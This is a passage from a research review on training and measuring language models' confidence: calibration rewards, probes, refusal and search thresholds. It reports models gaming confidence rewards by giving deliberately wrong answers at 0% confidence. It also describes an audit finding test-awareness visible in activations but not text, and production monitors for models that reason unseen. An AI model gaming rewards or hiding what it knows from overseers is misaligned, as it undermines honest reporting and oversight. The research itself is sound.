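| Ordinary reward, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The better calibration came with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). The confidence the model was trained to state also beat the linear probe on every measure, which counts against displaying a probe's score. But the probe may have been weak because it read only the model's final layer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that probes work best around 60 to 65% of the way through a model and do worse on unfamiliar questions the closer they are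 to the output.

The trained model writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the benefit of training doesn't depend on that analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip it, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results on mathematics were less impressive. RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier did equally well on ECE and ranked answers better (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). A variant of RLCR that was first trained on another model's written analyses of uncertainty ranked answers about as well as the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

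The best result in the table still has an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are often high in absolute terms. Their model could also give high confidence to two contradictory answers. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains confidence before and after the model reasons, also reports that calibration learned on maths problems carried over to science and trivia. But its models got only about 5% of SimpleQA questions right, so the calibration figures there are based on few correct answers.

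### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

RLCR's guarantee depends on how its two terms are weighted. If a developer rewards only accurate confidence, the expected reward at the best q is −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of zero when p is 0 or 1, so a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Doubling the penalty creates a milder version of the problem, because the expected reward at the best q becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half. If the model would get a question right 40% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

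Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn to exploit such rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of maths problems and two versions of HotpotQA. Rewarding only accurate confidence drove accuracy to nearly zero on all four. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 63% to 53% on easy questions, 43% to 23% on medium ones and 21% to 10% on hard ones. The model was apparently giving up where it expected to fail. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might prefer that to a guess, but would also lose answers the model could have got right. The same reward wiped out accuracy on one maths set and barely affected the other, so a developer who tested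 only on the second would have missed the problem.

With RLCR's own reward, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Tan and colleagues work out general conditions for a reward to be safe. One is that, at zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR's reward meets this condition because both earn 0. Doubling the penalty violates it, because a right answer then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0.

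They also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more heavily than equal underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. As expected, the trained models mostly erred in the direction that was punished less. A medical company could choose a model trained to lean towards doubt.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the same squared penalty without reinforcement learning. At the point where a model writes its confidence, it gives a probability to every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner works out the squared error that each number would bring and averages these errors, weighted by the probabilities:

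loss = Σ P(i) × (y − i/100)²

Here P(i) is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. On average, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the answer's true chance of being right. The training needed only 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four GPUs. It reduced the average ECE across five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for a Qwen model.

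Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.097 against 0.164. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so a model can learn to produce useful confidence numbers without self-knowledge. That is good for users, but it means a low ECE after training doesn't show that the model is reporting its own uncertainty.

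### Using a probe as the teacher

ConfTuner and RLCR both learn from whether each answer was right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* has the model learn from a probe's scores, with a method called Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation):

1. A reasoning model answers each trivia question in a training set 20 times. Each reply contains its reasoning, a short answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
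2. A linear probe, which the researchers have already fitted to labelled answers, reads the activations just before each answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
3. A script replaces the model's confidence with the probe's estimate, both at the end of the reply and wherever the reasoning mentions a confidence. The reasoning and the answer stay the same.
4. Another language model judges whether the tone of each reply fits its new number. The researchers keep one reply per question, the first to get full marks, starting with those whose scores are closest to the question's average.
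5. They fine-tune the base version of the model, from before post-training, on 10,000 of these replies.

In one example, the model names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe gives York about 66%, so the script changes 85 to 66 in both places it appears and leaves the rest of the reply, including "I'm not 100% sure", unchanged. The probe doesn't supply the right answer, and 66 is still too high for a wrong one, but it is an improvement on 85.

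Training uses the probe's internal estimate to improve how the model states its confidence, and the finished product contains no probe. The model writes its confidence as ordinary text, so the company can offer the model through a service that returns only text. Users never see a separate number that could conflict with what the model says.

A variant, Probe-SD-Q, labels every reply to a question with the average of the probe's 20 scores for that question. The researchers prefer it because the probe is good at separating questions the model can answer correctly from those it can't, but poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

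The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the three unfamiliar sets also consist of factual questions with short answers.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | Three unfamiliar sets: ECE | Three unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated confidence after rescaling | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
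| Training on the share of right samples | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Training on sampling consistency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Rescaling is not enough on unfamiliar questions, as the second row shows. It did as well as the best training method on questions like those used to fit it. But the model got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right and only 26% of the unfamiliar ones, so a scale fitted to TriviaQA gave far too much confidence on the unfamiliar questions. Probe-SD did much better there, lowering ECE from 0.542 to 0.113, and Probe-SD-Q lowered it to 0.099. Fine-tuning on replies with their original confidence numbers left it at 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new numbers.

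ConfTuner ranked answers better than Probe-SD on the unfamiliar sets and had a lower Brier score there. Its weakness is that it trains only the final number. About 22% of replies also mention a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those, ConfTuner's two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD. A user who opened the reasoning behind a ConfTuner answer might find "about 85%" there and 40% at the end, and wouldn't know which to believe.

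Training on the probe's scores works better than training on the share of right answers among the samples, which is surprising because that share is the more accurate label. The researchers suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn. A probe computes its score from the model's activations, so a student model can learn to compute something similar. The share of right answers also reflects things that the activations don't encode, which the student can only memorize question by question.

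To test this, they trained two hybrids. One ranked the replies as the probe did but took its values from the shares of right answers, and its ECE on the unfamiliar sets was 0.145. The other ranked the replies by those shares but took its values from the probe, and its ECE was 0.233. The probe's ranking therefore accounts for most of the benefit, which is consistent with the researchers' explanation.

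Some calibration is lost when the model is trained to state the probe's confidence. The probe averaged an ECE of about 0.06 on the same three sets, so a company that can run a probe in its product would still get somewhat better calibrated confidence from it than from what the trained model says.

The student also inherits the teacher's overconfidence in wrong answers that the model gives consistently. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers asked each question four times with the options in different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, every source of confidence stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67.

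### What trained confidence tracks

Training can also make stated confidence worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered a plan and a stopping rule before collecting the evaluation data, which makes a failure harder to explain away. The study used Gemma 3 4B, which initially stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions and got 57% of them right. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 training questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

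The plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false statements. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% whatever the question. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points. These results met the registered condition for stopping the project.

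Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, labeling this analysis as unplanned. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice with the format.

The rescued model wrote either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95% and 22% of those it marked 5%, so its stated confidence was off by about 18 points in both groups. Its accuracy was also still 7.5 points lower than before training. This is one small model and one training run, but the lesson applies more generally, because a model can't learn to express doubt from examples that contain hardly any.

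In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) raise the possibility that successful training teaches something other than what the developer intended. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match.

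The researchers then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or only consistency, meaning how far the model concentrates its probability on one option. The two usually go together, but they differ when the model strongly favors a wrong option. If it gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, while its consistency on their scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.88.

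On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When arithmetic-trained models answered questions on science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency. Across individual questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data, although this tendency was only moderate.

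Yax and colleagues explain this with two kinds of self-knowledge. Early in training, models learn to read how concentrated their own beliefs are, and this works on any subject. A model can also learn from experience that it is good at one type of sum and bad at another, as an outside observer could, but this tells it little about how good it is at medicine. A firmly held false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one. If so, no amount of training on other subjects would reveal the error.

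Yax and colleagues trained a linear probe together with each model and read the confidence from that probe. After this training, the models could no longer answer questions at all. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can extract from a model, but not what a user would read in its replies. This limitation weakens the case for displaying a probe's score as much as the case for training the model to state its confidence.

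The Probe-SD results are more encouraging, because they suggest that internal signals carry more than consistency outside the training data. If they carried only consistency, training on sampling consistency should have worked as well as training on the probe's scores. Instead, it gave an ECE of 0.236 on the unfamiliar sets, compared with 0.113 for the probe's scores. But those sets were all short factual questions, much like the trivia in the training data. A company that trains a model on trivia and then uses it to answer questions about drug interactions is moving much further from the training data.

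### Training for faithfulness on purpose

If trained confidence drifts towards consistency anyway, developers could make consistency the goal, as Yona and colleagues propose. This has the practical advantage of needing no answer key. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sampling consistency as the target confidence, whether or not the most common answer is right. *Position* (2026), an essay on training models to describe themselves accurately, points out that calibration, unlike other such tasks, requires an outside source of truth.

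Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, pursue this goal with a new form of reward. Yona is one of the authors. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence it writes, and the researchers compare it with the sentence's intrinsic confidence, which they estimate from repeated samples. A reply's faithfulness is the share of its sentences for which the two roughly agree. The model must also predict this share, and the researchers score the prediction:

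Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

For replies that are more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness signal by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the more accurately the model predicted how faithful its reply would be. Suppose the confidence fits in 80% of the sentences of such a reply. If the model predicted 90%, Z is 0.99 and the factor is 1.99. If it predicted 20%, the factor is 1.64. The model therefore learns most from faithful replies whose faithfulness it accurately predicted. Separate terms in the reward cover correct answers, ordinary calibration and format.

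Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions about relatively obscure facts and tested them on ten datasets, using a faithfulness score on which 1 is perfect. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 when self-prediction was left out. Self-prediction mattered more for Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with it and fell to 0.51 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61 with special prompting but no extra training.

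A product can show words instead of these numbers. In a second stage, another language model rewrites the reply and turns each confidence into a hedge, such as "probably" or "I may be mistaken". Human judges preferred these hedges to those of an earlier training method in at least 95% of comparisons, on criteria that included naturalness and helpfulness. The company could also adjust the style for patients or doctors without repeating the expensive training.

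Greater faithfulness didn't always bring better calibration. Llama's Brier score, computed here from its intrinsic confidence, improved from 0.33 to 0.26 with the full method but improved more, to 0.20, without the self-prediction. Liu and colleagues consider some trade-off between the two goals unavoidable and leave the choice to whoever deploys the model. The woman asking about her painkiller would presumably choose calibration, because she wants to know whether the answer is true, not whether the model would repeat it.

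Some evidence also suggests that trained models do more than copy the style of hedging. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that, after training, the activations from which a model produces its stated confidence contain more information about its uncertainty over the answer. When the researchers intervened on the activations, the stated confidence changed but the accuracy of the answers stayed largely the same. A model that hedged only because a question mentioned an obscure name would be unlikely to show this pattern.

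## The case for keeping the estimate off the screen

Whether a company displays a probe's score or retrains the model, the user still has to read how sure the model is and decide what to do. A woman who sees "55%" beside an answer about her painkiller still doesn't know whether to take the tablet. The company's software could instead use the estimate to decide when to look up drug interactions, pass the question to a pharmacist or decline to answer, and she would benefit without reading a score. The company could also store the estimate next to the model's stated confidence for its developers to study. Some researchers object to relying on a single number at all, because it leaves out the reason for the doubt.

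### What a single number leaves out

The woman can't tell from a score of 55% whether to supply a missing detail, such as the name of her tablets, or to ask a pharmacist. Neither would help if she is asking whether to put up with some pain to avoid a small risk to her kidneys, because the answer depends on how much each matters to her.

Yona and colleagues call a single score "insufficient" for this reason and want the wording to match the cause of the uncertainty, with "It depends on what you meant by X" for an ambiguous question and "I do not recall X" for missing knowledge. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) make the fuller argument in *Beyond Quantification*, with doctors, teachers and lawyers in mind. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge that more information could fill, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can legitimately interpret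 the same situation in different ways. They accept figures such as a 70% likelihood of bacterial infection, based on symptoms and test results, but object to using them for questions of interpretation.

Delacroix and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps visiting the doctor with vague, changing complaints, which might be a sign of domestic abuse. A diagnostic system could give probabilities for several illnesses, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse, given the risks of disclosure, and what to write in the record. They would have the system point out that the pattern of visits deserves attention and suggest giving the patient more time to talk. For a teacher marking a literature essay, they propose a "contestability indicator" that shows which comments rest on a disputed cultural interpretation and which concern technical problems with the writing.

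Delacroix and colleagues want each profession to work out these wordings together. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates, for example, would agree on when a system should raise a concern about abuse and in what language, and revise the rules as they learned. Delacroix and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time, and that most organizations adopt AI to save time. They also fear that professionals who see only the doubts that can be measured will get worse at noticing those that can't, though they offer no experimental evidence for this.

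The argument applies to a model's stated 90% as much as to a probe's 55%, so it supports using words instead of numbers of either kind. It barely applies to plain factual questions, but it does expose a weakness specific to probes. Developers can't train a probe on questions like whether the doctor should have asked about abuse, because those questions have no answer key. A probe trained on medical facts would still produce a number for that question, because its arithmetic works on any activations, and the doctor couldn't tell that the number was meaningless.

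### Refusing to answer

If the score stays hidden, the product needs a rule for acting on it. The simplest rule is to withhold any answer that scores below some threshold. This has a serious drawback, because every false alarm withholds a correct answer from a user.

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to measure how many right answers are lost when a confidence threshold filters out wrong ones. They generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew a confidence score for each. Scores tended to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones, with a large overlap. The researchers rescaled the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that any remaining problem had to come from weak discrimination (the AUROC was 0.71). They then raised the threshold step by step and counted the right and wrong answers that remained.

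To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the threshold has to remove four out of five of them. Because the scores overlap, it also removed 52% of the right answers. With better discrimination, the loss is smaller. For 1,000 questions, of which the model would answer 750 correctly, the results work out as follows:

| AUROC | Share of right answers lost | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Questions refused |
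|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 360 | 50 | 590 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | about 540 | 50 | about 410 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 712 | 50 | under 238 |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including the refused ones. In the first row, users see 410 answers, and 50 of those, or 12%, are still wrong.

Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly reach an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy, for example, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Their description of 0.95 as far above anything reported for tasks that depend on knowledge is a little too strong, since Obeso and colleagues reached 0.94 on short trivia answers with one small model. But their best figure on long answers was 0.90, so a chatbot that writes paragraphs about drugs would probably still lose a noticeable share of its right answers.

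The percentages depend on the simulated scores and the starting error rate. Two signals with the same AUROC can also lose different numbers of right answers at the same threshold, which is why Yona and colleagues ask developers to plot the right answers kept against the errors remaining at every threshold. Gemini 4 Carbon is already near the 5% target on Artificial Analysis's benchmark, but its score there doesn't show how many more questions it would have got right if it had answered every question, which is the loss the simulation measures.

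### Hedging, searching and human review

Hedging keeps the right answers that a refusal would throw away. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 60%. Refusing them all prevents 40 errors but loses 60 right answers, while adding "probably" to each one keeps the 60. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so under their definition the 40 hedged errors become hypotheses for the user to consider. Users still see 40 false statements, however, and the benefit depends on whether they treat hedged answers with more caution, which experiments would have to test.

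Searching is another way to make false alarms less harmful. With the threshold from the first row of the table, the product would run a search on 590 of the 1,000 questions. The model would have answered 390 of these correctly without searching, so those users lose a few seconds instead of an answer. The search might correct the other 200 answers, which would have been wrong. The 50 wrong answers above the threshold would still reach users unchecked.

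Because a false alarm now costs so little, the company can set the threshold much higher. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the harm done by a wrong answer and c the cost of a search. If a search always corrected the error, it would be worth running whenever

(1 − p) × L > c

If a wrong answer is 20 times as costly as a search, the product should search whenever p is below 95%. A refusal also has to count the value V of the right answer that the user might lose, so it is worthwhile only when

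(1 − p) × L > p × V

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the product should refuse to answer when p is below 80%. The painkiller answer, at 55%, is under both thresholds, so the product should search first and refuse only if the search doesn't resolve the question. Both rules treat p as a real probability, so the estimate must be calibrated even though nobody sees it.

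*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that look things up while answering, lists several signals that developers have used to trigger a search: low-probability tokens, disagreement between repeated answers, readings of internal states, and requests written by the model. The systems CtrlA, UAR and SEAKR use internal states, on the premise that these reflect a model's confidence more faithfully than its text does. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) also estimates confidence from hidden states and uses it to decide when to retrieve documents.

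When a model decides for itself whether to search, its decision can depend partly on how the question is worded. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions inside and outside their stored knowledge. About 58% of the outside questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with 1 of the 200 inside questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98 to 99% of the outside questions with a cue, but on only 77 to 82% of those without one. This matters for questions such as whether two drugs can be mixed, which usually don't contain a date. The researchers defined the cues after the experiment and call their definition crude. A probe that reads the model's activations could also learn to rely on these cues.

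A company could also avoid the question by having the model search every time. Yona and colleagues reply that this wastes effort, and that a model still needs to know how sure it is when a search result contradicts what it has learned. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) offers a stricter test of whether the estimate is worth having. It compares a system that uses confidence to decide how many passages to retrieve with one that chooses at random between fixed amounts, where both retrieve the same number per question on average. The estimate is useful only if the confidence-based system performs better.

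The comparison must also count the time the estimate takes. Many of these systems have the model write a first answer without documents, measure its confidence in that answer, and discard the answer if they decide to search. When *Know Before You Fetch* included this delay, the case for using confidence narrowed. A linear probe that reads the activations at the end of the question would avoid most of the delay, because it doesn't need a first answer.

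The other main option is to use the estimate to prompt human review. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, gives healthcare as an intuitive use, where a high uncertainty score would prompt an extra human check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a similar role in monitoring AI systems generally, where detecting a mistake can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. Even a fairly weak signal is useful for this. With the simulated scores that gave the AUROC of 0.71, a pharmacist who had time to check only the 100 lowest-scoring answers out of 1,000 would find about 60 errors, compared with 25 in a random 100.

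Anthropic already uses a hidden score to prioritize conversations for human review, although the score is for misuse, not factual errors. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each of Claude's responses, it adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes the kind of harm, a one-sentence explanation and a priority score. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the score comes from what the model writes, a company can keep a hidden score without reading any activations.

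Hiding the score keeps users from seeing where the company has set the threshold. The company pays for the searches and the pharmacists, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low. A patient who would want a second opinion on any answer below 80% might never learn that hers scored 75% and that the threshold was 70%. If an answer does fall below the threshold, but the search finds nothing and no pharmacist is available, the patient is left with the firm yes unless the product also changes the wording.

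### Keeping both numbers

A company can use the internal estimate and still keep the stated confidence. It could record both for every answer and have developers and auditors examine the difference between them, the confidence gap. If the model says it is 95% sure about the painkiller and the probe gives 55%, the gap is 40 points. A single gap means little, but if the average gap on drug interactions jumps from 10 points to 30 after an update, the developers know to investigate answers on that topic.

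Developers would still have to find out whether the model's stated confidence or the probe's estimate had gone wrong. The model may have become overconfident, or the update may have changed its activations so that the probe no longer reads them properly. To tell which, developers would need to check a sample of the answers against a reliable source. They should also rescale both numbers before logging the gap between them, or a model that is overconfident about everything will fill the log with large gaps. If a model reports 95% confidence on every question, the gap is 95 minus the estimate, so it adds no information to the estimate. Whether a gap could also be evidence of dishonesty is a separate and harder question.

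*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives a reason to keep the stated number even where a better estimate exists. Its method estimates a model's chance of success on a new task from its past attempts at similar tasks, using their outcomes and the confidence the model stated at the time. Removing stated confidence lowered AUROC by 0.08 on reasoning problems and by 0.12 on tasks for AI agents. Without it, the estimate mostly measured how hard the task was, and its ECE was still low only because its scores stayed close to the overall success rate. The method doesn't read activations, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence would add as much to a probe.

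Auditors have already found it useful to compare a model's internals with its words, though not yet for factual confidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It uses two copies of the model, one trained to describe activations in writing and the other to rebuild the activations from that description, so the description has to preserve information about them. During the audit, the tool uncovered cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although this did not appear in its text. The researchers corroborated their findings with other methods.

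Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now moving from audits into everyday monitoring. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that they are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Part of the motivation is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

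These monitors look for unwanted behavior, and a probe trained to predict factual errors might be more or less reliable than they are. Still, Anthropic can use an imperfect monitor because it has other safeguards. A patient who sees a percentage beside a firm "yes" may have no other way to check the answer.

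## Do the model's internals predict errors better than its words do?

Whether to show a probe's score, train the model on it or keep it hidden depends first on how much better the probe picks out wrong answers than the model's stated confidence does. If it does much better, a company has good reason to build one. If the two do about equally well, the company could rescale the number the model already states, which costs far less.

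### A direct comparison

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which introduced the Probe-SD training method, also compares a linear probe of the model's internals with the model's stated confidence. The researchers tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets of short-answer factual questions. Each model answered every question ten times and gave a confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer. The researchers had fitted the probe to about 10,000 answers to other questions from one of the sets, TriviaQA, so the other three sets were new to it.

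The probe beat the stated number on ECE, AUROC and Brier score, on all four sets and for both models, which makes 24 wins in 24 comparisons. Its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. These are three of the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set | Answers right | Stated: ECE | Probe: ECE | Stated: AUROC | Probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
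| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |

The AUROC columns are the fairer comparison because the stated confidence numbers had not been rescaled. The probe's AUROC is 0.10 to 0.12 higher in each row.

The fourth set, SimpleQA, is so hard that Qwen got under 7% of it right. The probe barely separated right answers from wrong ones there, with a resolution of 0.004 against 0.001 for the stated number, so nearly all of its advantage came from giving low scores overall. Those low scores are still useful to a user because they were closer to Qwen's actual accuracy, averaging roughly 14% while its stated confidence averaged roughly 73%.

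The study also tested confidence based on token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.636 on TriviaQA and did worse than the model's stated confidence. This fits Kumaran's finding that token probabilities can be a poor guide once a model has reasoned at length. In this study, the internals predicted errors better than stated confidence only when a trained probe read them.

### A score for the question more than the answer

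A confidence score can get a high AUROC over all the answers by being lower on questions the model finds hard, or by being higher for right answers than for wrong ones to the same question. To isolate the second effect, the researchers kept only the questions on which a model's ten answers included both right and wrong ones, and compared scores within each question. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.596 and 0.544. Counting how often the model gave each answer did about as well as the probe, at 0.637 and 0.669.

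For someone who asks once and reads one answer, this matters less than it seems to. The model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only about a quarter of the questions. On the rest, it was right every time or wrong every time, so a score for the question was also a score for the answer. If the scores are calibrated, about 55% of the answers scored at 55% will still be right.

The weakness shows when the woman with the painkiller asks again. Suppose the chatbot would say yes six times out of ten and no the other four. The probe might score the yes at 55% and the no at 52%, although the two answers can't both be more likely right than wrong. If her second answer is the opposite of her first and has nearly the same score, the scores won't help her choose. She can still tell from them that the question is hard for the model, which is a reason to ask a pharmacist.

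A company gains little by using the probe to choose an answer for the user. When the model answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, and the most common answer was right 77.1% of the time. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 87.9% of the questions, so the probe missed an available right answer on about 10% of them. On Natural Questions, the probe's choice was right less often than the most common answer, 45.8% against 49.2%.

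Stated confidence also does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones when the model is judging an answer it didn't write. Kim and Kang gave models a question and an answer and asked only for the probability that the answer was right. On average, the models gave the reference answer a probability just 0.056 higher than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They gave both answers the same probability in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher one in 22%.

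### How the measurement can pick the winner

Kim and Kang's main experiment concerns token probabilities, which can be better or worse calibrated than stated confidence depending on the text placed before the answer. For the same answers, the average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them. A company that chose a threshold of 0.5 under one prompt and used it under the other would be applying a different rule. Changing the text moved the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average size of that difference, 0.304.

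This can happen without a request for confidence. In one test, stated confidence led by 0.15 AUROC when the prompt contained only the question, but adding an instruction to reply with a short guess put token probabilities ahead by 0.02. The shift also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The marking rule also affects the comparison. A stricter rule requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved the ECE difference by 0.18 in favour of token probabilities after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

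Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral, and that developers should measure a confidence score under the prompt they will use it with. When a chatbot rates its own answers, that is the prompt that produced them, and under that prompt token probabilities ranked answers somewhat better than stated confidence did. Their result therefore mildly favours the internal score in this case, though it is also a reason for caution about published comparisons. They did not test probes, but a probe's input also depends on the preceding text, so a company would be wise to fit and test one under its product's real prompt.

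Stated confidence is at least as fragile. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked five small Qwen models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering (1 point if right, −2 if wrong) and passing (0 points). If the three formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly. The paper set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. It found 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

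The choice format shows that the models' stated confidence meant little, because they often didn't act on it. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is more than two-thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. The Qwen models stated confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but passed in 27% of those cases.

The researchers then compared three signals on the 842 test questions that had all three. They had already rescaled both the stated confidence and the probe's scores, so the table avoids the usual bias against stated confidence.

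| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

After rescaling, the probe's calibration was no better than that of the stated labels, but its resolution was about 60% higher. Comparing them on ECE alone would have shown no advantage for the probe. The probe might have done better with different training, since the researchers had trained it to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was right.

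One problem with stated confidence is that models use so few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight values across a whole set of classification questions, and that more than half of its replies gave exactly 95%. A product team that wants to check the least certain tenth of answers can't find them if half the answers are tied.

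Their remedy is to weight the stated digits by the probabilities the model gives them. In simplified form, suppose a model is about to write "95", but gives that number a probability of 0.6, "85" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.1. The weighted average is 88.5. On another question, the model might give "95" nearly all the probability, and the average would be close to 95. Both replies would show "95", but the average distinguishes them without extra computation. This method gave the best results of those compared. It scored 2.3 points above the plain stated number on a measure of how accurate the remaining answers are as a product rejects the least confident ones. It needs token probabilities but no probe or labelled answers, so a company that wants to build a probe should first check that the probe beats this method.

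Merdjanovska and colleagues found another way that the choice of measurement can affect which method ranks best. Because so many answers have the same score, the score gives no order for rejecting them, and researchers must decide how to draw the curve through the tied answers. Sampling consistency ranked best or worst depending on whether they drew that part as steps or as a straight line.

### Hedges, numbers and probabilities in many models

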